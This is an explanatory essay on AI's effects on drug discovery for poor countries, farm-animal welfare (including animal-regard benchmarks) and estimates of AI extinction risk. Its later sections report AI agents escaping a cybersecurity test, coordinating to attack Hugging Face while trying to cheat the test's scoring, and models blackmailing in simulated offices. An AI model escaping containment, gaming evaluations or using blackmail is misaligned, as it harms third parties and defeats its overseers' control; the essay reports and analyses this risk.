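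Amodei's prediction depends on AI making basic discoveries as well as designing drugs, and his company, Anthropic, announced such a discovery in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that its Claude model made the discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats, similar to those in CRISPR, in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside the genes for a known enzyme and a mystery protein.

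Human scientists did the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks Anthropic released.

Days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned whether Claude had made the discovery on its own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the discovery matched its work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports that the team had studied the system for four years without publishing its results and had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years. Anthropic replied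 that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on what users typed, and that its biologists could not see that text.

If Mestre's account is right, people knew about the system before Claude found it. That doesn't prove that Claude learned about it from them, and outsiders can't tell without Anthropic's records. Either way, the earlier work reduces the difference Claude made, because the Copenhagen team might well have published before long. Claude may still have saved weeks or months of an expert's time, which would add up if AI could repeat the search thousands of times with different enzymes.

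### Drugs for people who can't pay

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 14% of the world's people but 0.7% of its researchers, according to Dattani and Trefethen. Health spending is about $12,000 per person a year in the United States and $90 in Nigeria, so companies have much more to gain from a psoriasis pill than from a drug for a disease found mainly in poor villages. Cheaper research on both would not change that.

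Poor people benefit from some drugs that companies develop for the rich. Most of the money Gilead makes from lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV, will come from the United States, but Trefethen expects women in southern Africa to benefit most. This happens with HIV because people in rich countries get it too. Rich countries have much less reason to develop drugs for cholera, because clean water and sewers have largely eliminated it there.

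Some neglected diseases may be easier for AI than cancer or Alzheimer's. Dattani points out that they often have a single cause, such as one pathogen, and that researchers have tried fewer ideas. Trials can also be quick, since researchers can tell within weeks whether a malaria drug has cleared the parasite from a patient's blood. But AI lacks data on these diseases because nobody has collected much. Donors could make AI more useful against them by paying for data collection.

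Someone must also pay for the trials. Leaving aside the cost of making the drug and the years of waiting, a company will want to run them only if:

chance of success × sales if the drug succeeds > cost of the trials

Suppose the trials cost $60 million and the drug has a 10% chance of success. The company then needs to expect sales of at least $600 million if the drug succeeds ($60 million ÷ 0.10). If AI doubles the chance of success, the company needs only $300 million. But if patients and their governments could pay only $100 million, no company would run the trials even with AI's help.

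Donors could make up the difference with a purchase commitment, a promise to buy a drug at an agreed price only if someone develops one that works. In this example they would have to promise $500 million without AI but only $200 million with it. Even with AI, the drug would still depend on the commitment. Donors made such a commitment, worth $1.5 billion, for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Companies had already developed much of the science by then, so the scheme is better evidence about getting doses made than about starting new research.

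A prize pays a lump sum for the invention, however many doses people use. This suits antibiotics better than a payment per dose, which would reward companies for selling drugs that doctors should use sparingly. Universities and small companies often can't wait years for either kind of reward. They need grants to pay for trials in advance, and the donor loses that money if the drug fails.

Free computing could help a laboratory in Accra or Nairobi that can't afford to run large AI models, but it reduces only the cost of finding candidate drugs. If finding a candidate cost $3 million and testing it cost $60 million, free computing would save at most 5% of the total. If a donor offered free computing but no money for trials, the laboratory might find more promising molecules that nobody tests.

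## Judging whether AI helps or harms farm animals

How farm animals live depends on what farmers find profitable, what the law allows and what shoppers buy, and AI could change all three. The animals can't choose better conditions for themselves, whereas a purchase commitment can help poor patients because they will take a good medicine once somebody has paid for it.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that people kill more than 70 billion farmed land animals and over 100 billion farmed fish each year. That is about 21 animals for every person alive. Most of the land animals are chickens.

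Crowding causes much of farm animals' suffering, because animals in packed sheds and tanks catch diseases, injure one another and can do little of what they would naturally do. Breeding adds to it, since meat chickens grow so fast that they often develop leg and heart problems. Farmers often castrate piglets without pain relief, and hatcheries kill male chicks because they will never lay eggs. Many animals are also slaughtered without stunning, which is meant to make them unconscious first.

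AI could change how many animals there are or how much each one suffers:

total suffering = number of animals × average suffering per animal

Nobody can measure suffering precisely enough to fill in the second number, but the equation helps show when an apparent improvement might make things worse. It counts every extra animal as a loss, which is reasonable only if most lives on factory farms are not worth living.

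### Cheaper and better substitutes for meat

Alternative proteins would reduce the number of farm animals if enough people bought them instead of meat, milk and eggs. Whether they do depends mainly on taste and price, and AI might improve both.

A company that wants to imitate a sausage or a cheese needs plant ingredients that behave like the original when heated, cut and chewed. It can measure the chemistry and texture of many ingredients, make some mixtures, and train a model to predict how untested mixtures will turn out. Training it to predict taste also requires tasters' scores. *What could AI mean for animals?*, a newsletter from the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes two such systems, NotCo's Giuseppe and Climax Foods' Deep Plant Intelligence. Both are supposed to search huge numbers of plant combinations for the closest match to an animal product.

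Meat grown from cells has a different problem. The cells need a liquid, called a growth medium, that contains sugars, amino acids, vitamins and proteins that make cells divide. The medium is expensive, and there are far too many possible recipes to test. With 20 ingredients and three possible amounts of each, the number is:

3^20 ≈ 3.5 billion recipes

A laboratory might test 50 recipes for the medium, train a model on the results, and use the model to choose the next 50. If the model is good, the laboratory finds a cheap recipe after a few hundred tests. AI programs that predict protein shapes could also help design cheaper versions of the proteins in the medium.

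These methods make sense, but Open Philanthropy found it hard to tell whether companies were using AI to improve their products or their investor presentations. Models need a lot of data, but there is little on alternative protein ingredients, and most of it is covered by patents or kept as trade secrets. A donor could therefore help every company at once by paying researchers to test ingredients and publish the results, including the failures.

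The evidence of a gain would be convincing if people in a blind tasting preferred the AI's recipe to one that food scientists had developed in the same time, or if the AI's recipe cost less per kilogram. But such a gain helps animals only to the extent that people eat the new product instead of animal products. If a new plant burger sells a million portions, and 600,000 of them go to people who would otherwise have eaten an older plant burger, it replaces at most 400,000 portions of meat.

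Open Philanthropy is more hopeful about the longer term. Even with advanced AI, a chicken still has to eat, move and grow a skeleton, which limits how cheap its meat can become. Cells from animals, plants or fungi have fewer such limits, so very capable AI might eventually make foods from them that are cheaper and tastier than meat. This is a good argument about what is technically possible, but it is less useful for predicting how quickly people would switch, since many are strongly attached to the food they grew up with.

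### Sensors in sheds and slaughterhouses

Precision livestock farming uses sensors, cameras and software to monitor and manage farm animals. Some of these tools could clearly help the animals. AudioT warns farmers when chickens' distress calls suggest disease or crushing. Smartguard prompts a sow to move when she is about to crush her piglets. In Dutch slaughterhouses, AI4Animals monitors how workers treat the animals.

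A farmer will usually act on a warning if acting saves money. Suppose a chicken is worth $3 and a visit from a vet costs $100. Calling the vet for one sick bird isn't worth it, but calling about an infection that could kill 500 birds is, because the visit could save $1,500 of stock. Sensors are therefore most likely to reduce outbreaks and accidents, and will do less for a lame bird that keeps gaining weight.

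The same technology can also make it less risky to crowd animals. Disease spreads faster in a crowded shed, but a farmer who can spot an outbreak early can keep more birds in it. Open Philanthropy thinks applications that raise productivity greatly outnumber those that improve welfare. It cites a shrimp producer that used Microsoft's Smartfarm to raise output per acre by 50%, presumably by packing the shrimp more closely. IBM's Pig Scale helps farmers get pigs to the best weight for slaughter.

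The industry's record supports this pessimism. It quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, which cut costs, but it has mostly avoided a vaccine that replaces surgical castration and a way of sexing chicks in the egg so that hatcheries needn't kill males after they hatch. Many farms don't even have air conditioning or fire sprinklers.

### When better lives are outweighed by more animals

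Suppose sensors cut the suffering of each animal by 10% but also make meat cheaper, so that people eat more of it. If the number of animals rises by 5%, total suffering still falls:

0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945

If the number rises by 15%, total suffering goes up:

0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035

The two effects cancel if the number of animals rises by about 11% (1 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.11). With a larger improvement, the number could rise much more before the effects cancel.

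| Cut in suffering per animal | Rise in numbers that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

Whether the number of chickens would rise by 11% depends on how much prices fall and how shoppers respond. If each 1% fall in the price of chicken raises sales by 0.7%, farmers would have to cut the price by 16% to sell 11% more (11.1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 16). A sensor system that cuts the price by 3% would raise sales by only about 2%, and a real 10% improvement in welfare would easily outweigh that increase.

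A bigger danger is that the 10% improvement never happens. If farmers use the sensors to crowd birds more closely, each bird might suffer 5% more while numbers rise by 2%, and total suffering would be about 7% higher (1.05 × 1.02 ≈ 1.07). A campaigner deciding whether to oppose a particular system should therefore look first at its effect on each animal, by checking whether farms that install it also keep more animals per square metre. A law that limits crowding would let animals benefit from better monitoring without letting farmers use it to pack them more closely.

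### Breeding animals that suffer less, or seem to

Breeders choose the parents of the next generation by scoring animals on traits such as growth and feed use. Cameras and software let them score far more animals on far more traits, a method called digital phenotyping. Open Philanthropy worries that chicken breeders will use it to make birds grow even faster.

Faster growth helps animals in one way, because farms need fewer birds when each one is larger. If each chicken yields 20% more meat, farms need 17% fewer chickens to produce the same amount (1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83). But total suffering still rises if each bird suffers over 20% more, which is possible if its legs can no longer carry it.

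Breeders could instead use the same tools to select for strong legs and resistance to disease, and customers or regulators could insist that they do. Even then, breeders might select for the wrong trait. If a breeder used microphones to pick the chickens that make the fewest distress calls, the flock would grow quieter over several generations. The birds might be healthier, or they might be in as much pain as before but call less. To tell which, researchers would need to measure something the breeder had not selected for, such as stress hormones or joint damage found after death.

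Some people would go further and genetically alter farm animals to feel less pain. If this worked, the animals would suffer less. Critics could reply that the change would remove the animals' warning of injury and give farmers less reason to treat them well.

### Tools for campaigners and the industry

Many large food companies have promised to buy only cage-free eggs, and checking whether they do takes a lot of dull work. AI could compare thousands of company reports with these promises and flag companies that are behind. Charities can also use it to draft legal complaints, translate campaign material and find donors, including people who have grown rich from AI.

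Meat producers can use the same models for lobbying and advertising. They have more money, but a charity with five employees may gain more from cheap extra labour than a company that already has a legal department. It is hard to say which side will benefit more. A reader of Open Philanthropy's newsletter worried that undercover footage from farms, which has persuaded many people to donate or campaign, may become less persuasive once viewers suspect that any shocking video is fake.

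### How benchmarks measure a model's regard for animals

AI models also affect animals through the advice they give and, increasingly, the decisions they make. AnimalHarmBench was the first standard benchmark, or fixed set of tests, for comparing models on this subject. It had more than 3,000 questions, some generated for the purpose and some taken from Reddit. Other AI models rated whether each answer raised or lowered the risk of harm to animals.

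The judges agreed with one another only moderately, and the scoring had an odd bias. An answer lost marks if it could help someone break the law, even to rescue an animal, according to Sentient Futures, the organisation behind the benchmark. The scoring treated legal practices such as intensive farming as neutral. A model could therefore do well by refusing to answer or by deferring to the law.

AnimalHarmBench 2.0, since renamed ANIMA, scores a model's reasoning on 13 criteria. They include whether the answer considers the animals' interests, offers practical ways to reduce harm and admits uncertainty about which creatures can feel. The scores run from 0 to 1.

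| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 |
| Grok-4-fast | 0.704 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.650 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.555 |

These scores partly measure whether a model's answers match its examiners' ethics. In one question, the model had to choose between saving a farmed pig and a wild boar. Claude Haiku chose the boar because losing it would do more ecological damage, and it lost marks for prejudice against domesticated animals. A reader objected that the answer might be wrong but showed no obvious prejudice, and the penalty does seem harsh for an answer based on concern for ecosystems.

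Still, the benchmark appears to rank models in the right order. *An empirical review of the animal harm benchmark* tested one model under a range of instructions, from treating animals as unfeeling machines to rejecting all discrimination between species. The benchmark ranked the versions correctly and detected even subtle differences. But this doesn't show that a gain of 0.1 is equally important everywhere on the scale.

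Later results show that the ranking can change quickly. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* presents a public leaderboard built by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that tries to make AI models care more about animals. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, although Opus 4.5 had come last. Almost all the models did worse when concern for animals conflicted with cultural or religious practices, and scores also fell in languages other than English. When CaML showed models the marking criteria, they scored almost perfectly, so they can evidently give considerate answers but often don't unless prompted. A developer could also raise its score by training a model to recognise the test.

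Jotautaitė and colleagues tested moral judgement more directly with SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 statements that show disregard for animals, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned using animals for fur 49% of the time and for meat 28% of the time, a pattern similar to Western opinion. In a separate writing task, the models often justified harm to farmed animals but refused to justify harm to other animals.

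### What models do when they have a job to finish

A model that writes kindly about animals may still ignore their welfare while carrying out a task. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book tourist activities for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Each list of activities included at least one that exploited animals and at least one that did not. Choosing at random would have avoided the harmful activities 65% of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so 19% of the time.

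This doesn't mean that the models preferred cruelty, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful activity the best match for the customer's request. An agent that cared only about pleasing the customer would score below chance. When the instructions said the agent worked for a travel company that values people, animals and places, scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The test covered bulls, elephants, dolphins and other animals that people use for entertainment, so it provides indirect evidence about chickens and fish.

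*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a game in which nine models drove tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel out of roughly 200. Tractors always had enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything. All nine models avoided rocks almost perfectly, because rocks damaged the tractor, so they could clearly work the controls.

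When the instructions said the crew would be scored partly on moral conduct, models drove over between 0.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 98.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the animals. Terra also brought in the best harvest, so sparing the animals barely reduced its harvest. Without the references to morality, all six models that reason before answering drove over more than 84% of the animals. Even with the moral instruction, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%.

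Every model ran over wild animals more often than farm animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues found the opposite when models wrote about harm. The HarvestBench researchers suspect that the models they tested were protecting the farmer's property. If so, this tendency would do little to protect farm animals from slaughter, because their owners plan to kill them.

It is only a game, and models may act differently when they control real machinery. But both experiments suggest that a model's treatment of animals depends heavily on its instructions, and a poultry company will write the instructions for its own AI. Advocates who persuade an AI developer to make a change may therefore also have to persuade the businesses that use the model.

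### What developers tell their models about animals

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, puts human safety and human rights first among its most basic principles. This leaves open how much weight a model should give to animals' interests when no human right is at stake. Open Philanthropy reviewed the missions and principles of six leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that none mentioned animals.

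That has begun to change. CaML reports that Anthropic added an explicit instruction about not harming non-human animals to Claude's constitution, which sets out the model's values, and credits this for the jump between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The explanation is plausible, though the two models presumably differ in other ways. Since July 2025, Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI has listed risk to non-human welfare among the systemic risks for developers to consider. A small group of advocates had spent about eight months pressing for this.

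Such rules can conflict with others. In the same constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to moralise when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, but ANIMA rewards models for raising animal welfare unprompted. If someone asks how to roast a chicken, a comment about factory farms could improve the model's score but annoy the user. A developer that loses customers this way will probably reverse the change. A more promising rule would have the model mention welfare when it affects the user's decision, such as when someone is designing a chicken coop.

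Training can also change a model's values, at least for a while. CaML raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.555 to 0.723 by training it on about 3,000 documents that associated concern for animals with good results. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that training on similar documents produced a score of 77%, compared with 40% for training on questions and answers. The comparison was uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. More importantly, the advantage disappeared after the model trained on 5,000 unrelated examples. Companies train their models on far more than that, so they would have to take steps to preserve the effect.

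### Would AI that follows human wishes keep factory farms?

AI developers try to align their models with what people want. Since most people buy meat from factory farms, AI that served their present preferences would probably help produce more of it. Open Philanthropy points out that people could already afford to end factory farming many times over and choose not to. More wealth from AI would not obviously change that choice.

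But people also want things that conflict with factory farming. Many say they oppose cruelty to animals, and would object if someone treated dogs the way farms treat pigs. AI that helped people act on the values they would hold after careful thought might therefore turn them against factory farms. Jotautaitė and colleagues cite research in which children were much less inclined than adults to put humans ahead of animals, which is some evidence that attitudes are not fixed. Still, nobody knows what people would conclude if they thought it through, and a company has little reason to build a shopping assistant that questions what people buy.

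Prices could affect farm animals more than people's values do. A farmer who cares about animals can't spend much on them if competitors sell cheaper meat, and an AI system running the farm would face the same pressure. If alternative proteins became cheaper and better than meat, most factory farms could close without anyone changing their mind about animals. Subsidies might keep some open even after demand had fallen. The US government, for example, already buys surplus farm products.

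### The dispute among advocates

Advocates disagree about what to do partly because they disagree about how soon AI will transform the world. In 2025 the animal charity Anima International asked for advice on this, and two people who mostly work on AI spent two or three days on what they called a shallow review. They concluded that animal advocates should not radically change their work yet, but should heavily discount any benefit that takes years to arrive.

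Their reasoning is easy to show with numbers. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that AI changes the world so much that a reform stops mattering. The chance that it still matters is:

after 2 years: 0.9^2 = 81%

after 10 years: 0.9^10 = 35%

after 20 years: 0.9^20 = 12%

For one set of corporate campaigns in Poland, the estimated median time that companies' promises would stay relevant fell from 37 years to 9 after a rough allowance for AI. The reviewers suggested a simple rule of ignoring all benefits more than ten years away.

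This favours projects that help animals soon. The Shrimp Welfare Project gives producers electrical stunners so that shrimp are unconscious when they die. One commenter on the review estimated that a donation takes about 1.6 years to put a stunner into use. If the stunner then helps shrimp for ten years, 84% of its benefit arrives within ten years of the donation, but only 34% within five. A law that takes eight years to pass would deliver a much smaller share of its benefit in either period.

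The reviewers were sceptical of campaigns against precision livestock farming for the same reason. They thought lobbying for rules would take years and have limited effect even if AI progressed slowly. If it progressed quickly, the technology would soon be out of date. They had looked at the question only briefly, and they supported using sensors to improve welfare and pursuing any quick wins. Their argument is weakest where a government is already writing rules, because campaigners there could secure a limit on crowding within a year or two.

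Other commenters thought the discount was too steep. One described six possible futures for a promise by McDonald's to use cage-free eggs, and in three of them the company and its promise survived. The reviewers replied that companies had already used a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to drop such promises, so a complete upheaval of the economy would give them a stronger excuse. Another commenter expected AI to take 20 years to automate all remote work and preferred a discount of 3% a year. At that rate, 74% of a benefit due in ten years would still count (0.97^10), and ordinary campaigns for better laws would look about as worthwhile as they did before.

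Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* argues for shaping the values of AI because AI systems may soon run much of the economy, including food production, with little human oversight. The values that developers give them now could then affect trillions of animals. The charity has set up a team to work on this. Such work can be cheap. One full-time person, with help from others and a few hundred dollars of computing, produced the first AnimalHarmBench in about three months. CaML says employees at AI companies have told it that a lack of benchmarks was the main obstacle to acting.

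The 2025 review questioned whether such changes would last, since developers may train future models quite differently. It also warned that a narrow value could backfire. For example, an AI told to improve the lives of farmed animals might keep farms going so that it had animals to help. One commenter replied that an AI that misunderstood its instructions so badly would endanger everyone, and that the harm to animals would be the smallest part of the problem. Either way, the reviewers were sensible to prefer general values, such as concern for all sentient beings, to rules about hens. The results from CaML and HarvestBench support their doubt that the changes would last, because a little further training or a few lines of instructions undid much of the effect. A commitment in a developer's published principles might last longer than these effects.

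Advocates who find both the discounting and the long-term forecasts unconvincing can build flexible capacity, for example by learning to use AI tools, getting to know people at AI companies, saving money to spend later, or hiring researchers who can change direction when the situation becomes clearer. The reviewers favoured this over a mass movement devoted to AI and animals. They especially wanted people to watch for decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as a treaty that permanently protects traditional farming. They also expected wild animals to matter more than farm animals after a transformation, since people might keep wildlife for sentimental reasons long after they stop needing livestock. But flexible capacity can use up money for years without helping any animal, so a donor should ask what would lead the organisation to act.

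Some advocates might do more for animals by joining general AI risk work. If AI systems escape human control, promises from food companies and AI developers probably won't hold, and the reviewers thought that some projects not aimed at animals could help them most in the long run. But if humans stay in control, their demand for meat will continue to affect how animals are treated, and people disagree about how the farm-animal worldview should rank human extinction. Open Philanthropy advises advocates to keep trying to change what people think about animals as long as people decide how to use AI, which fits this uncertainty.

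## Turning the risk of extinction into expected lives

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems act as humans intend, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he later added that the risk from today's models is low. He worries about superintelligence because researchers have no plan yet for aligning it with human aims.

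If he is even roughly right, AI is one of the most likely causes of death for almost everyone alive, including the pupils and patients whom AI benefit work tries to help. But to compare work on a 10% risk with buying bed nets, a donor needs to know how much their money would lower that risk.

### The steps between a capable AI and extinction

For AI to kill everyone within ten years, four things have to happen:

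1. AI that is capable enough arrives in time.
2. It pursues ends its makers did not intend, or someone misuses it.
3. Safeguards fail, including monitoring and attempts to switch it off.
4. Everyone dies, where a lesser disaster would have left survivors.

The chance of extinction is the chance of the first step, multiplied by the chance of each later step if the earlier ones have happened. With made-up numbers, two forecasters might reason like this:

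| Step | Worried forecaster | Doubtful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI arrives within ten years | 70% | 20% |
| It has unintended aims, or someone misuses it | 60% | 20% |
| Safeguards fail | 50% | 10% |
| Everyone dies | 50% | 5% |
| Extinction within ten years | 10.5% | 0.02% |

They never differ by more than a factor of ten on any one step, yet their final answers differ by a factor of over 500. When steps are multiplied together, a forecaster who sets each number slightly too low gets a final answer that is far too low. This method can also leave out other routes to the same result. For example, 80,000 Hours points out that people could use AI to design biological weapons even if it never replaces much human labour.

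Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the later steps offer almost no protection. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and can't choose the aims that result. They say a superintelligence with the wrong aims would seek resources that people need to live and would win any conflict over them, leaving no survivors to learn from the mistake. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article calls the book the most extreme form of this view. The Bloomberg article itself concluded that AI will probably not kill us all, though the odds that it will are worryingly high.

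Yudkowsky and Soares have good grounds for saying that nobody can yet check what aims training has produced. It is less clear that the first serious failure must also be the last. AI systems may misbehave badly while they are still too weak to overpower people, which would give people a chance to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a fix for a weak system may not work on a much stronger one.

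Forecasters also disagree about the last step, from catastrophe to extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 forecasters. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that some forecasters thought an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing the millions of people who live in remote places. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, or might use up things people need to survive, even if it didn't set out to kill anyone. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, but only a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. These forecasts imply that most AI catastrophes of that size would leave survivors.

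### How soon capable AI might arrive

The largest survey evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 and published its latest results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

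These researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 the date was 2059, and in 2023 it was 2047. But AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and that date was 2098. A 56-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions is a good reason not to rely heavily on either. The researchers also replied in December 2024, before the 2025 and 2026 models existed, and the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies.

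Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics, gave a median year of 2047 for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. People inside AI companies tend to expect it sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. It also cites a more cautious forecast from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8% to 20% chance that one measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029. Given these forecasts, AI capable enough for the first step could well arrive within ten years, but many informed people think it probably won't.

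### AI agents that broke out of their tests

Until recently, evidence about the second and third steps came mostly from laboratory experiments. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, had seen models resort to blackmail in simulated offices. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack.

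The researchers running the test did not know the attack was happening, according to Insider.gr, and other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents. The attack is therefore direct evidence that agents can pursue goals their makers did not intend, coordinate with one another, and get past a barrier meant to contain them.

It is much weaker evidence about extinction. METR and Redwood found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Breaking into a company's computers is far easier than killing billions of people who are trying to stay alive. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), optimists said that even a very strong AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attempts easy to stop. That protection would shrink if robots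 improved or if an AI could pay people to help it or trick them into doing so.

The incidents might lower the risk by frightening people into acting. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. OpenAI paused training of a powerful model after the attack. It is hard to say whether such reactions will last, because companies still face the competition that encouraged risky testing.

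### Why the published estimates differ so much

Many of the best-known estimates are answers to different questions. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in full in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The question had no deadline. It also included futures in which AI runs the world but everyone stays alive, which would still be a terrible loss.

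The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%. The median had doubled from 5% the year before, but the mean had risen only from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models and got much the same answer, but models are trained on what people write, so this adds little independent evidence.

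The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has firm deadlines but a lower threshold than extinction. In May and June 2026, the institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed over 10% of people within five years. The 2022 tournament covered both that risk and the risk of AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, which counted as extinction.

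| Who answered | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% die | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts in 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% die | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI experts in 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters in 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The risk by 2100 can be 3% even if the risk this decade is tiny, as the table shows. Other published figures use an even lower threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. But losses of $100 billion were enough to count, so we can learn almost nothing about extinction from the result.

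Statements from insiders vary in the same way. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He was describing loss of control, which people could survive.

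Neither group of forecasters is an obvious authority. People who fear AI are more likely to work on its safety and to speak publicly about it, so the most vocal insiders are a poor sample of their profession. The superforecasters have a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has tested how well they predict new technologies decades ahead. They also finished their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

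None of the panels estimated the chance of extinction within ten years, but we can make a rough guess from their answers. In 2022 the AI experts thought extinction by 2050 was about a fifth as likely as a catastrophe killing over 10% of people (1.1% compared with 5%). If the same ratio holds for the 2026 panel, its answers imply a risk of extinction by 2050 of about 1% with rapid progress and 0.2% with slow progress. The ten-year risk would be lower, so Hubinger's estimate is more than ten times the panel's.

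### From a probability to a price per life

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 therefore saves:

8.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 820,000 expected lives

The expected number of lives saved is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Work to reduce AI risk will most likely make no difference to whether people survive, but there is a small chance that it saves everyone.

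GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities, has generally estimated that its top charities save a life for somewhere between $3,000 and $6,000. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. AI risk work matches that if $1 billion cuts the chance of extinction by:

200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1 in 41,000

At $3,000 per life, it would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 25,000. The comparison can also be adjusted for age, because malaria charities mostly save young children. If each child gains 60 years of life and the average person alive today has 40 left, matching the $5,000 charity would require cutting the risk by about 1 in 27,000. None of these adjustments changes the rough size of the answer.

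The calculation gives no weight to future generations, so a donor who holds the person-affecting view can accept it. But it depends on the danger being close. Most people alive now will have died of something else by 2100, so preventing an extinction in that year would save few of them.

Gregory Lewis made an early version of the argument in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He considered extinction from any cause, counted only people already alive, and estimated a cost of roughly $9,200 per year of life saved. That compares reasonably well with what rich countries pay for medical treatment. But a charity that gives a child 60 more years for $5,000 pays only about $83 per year, so on Lewis's numbers it does over 100 times as much good per dollar.

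More optimistic inputs reverse the result. If the risk is 10% and $1 billion removes a hundredth of it, the money saves 8.2 million expected lives at about $122 each.

Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman applied the same reasoning to governments in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argued that the United States could spend $400 billion on measures against several kinds of catastrophe, including ones from AI, and cut the risk over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. For 330 million Americans, that is:

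330 million × 0.001 = 330,000 expected lives

$400 billion ÷ 330,000 ≈ $1.2 million per life

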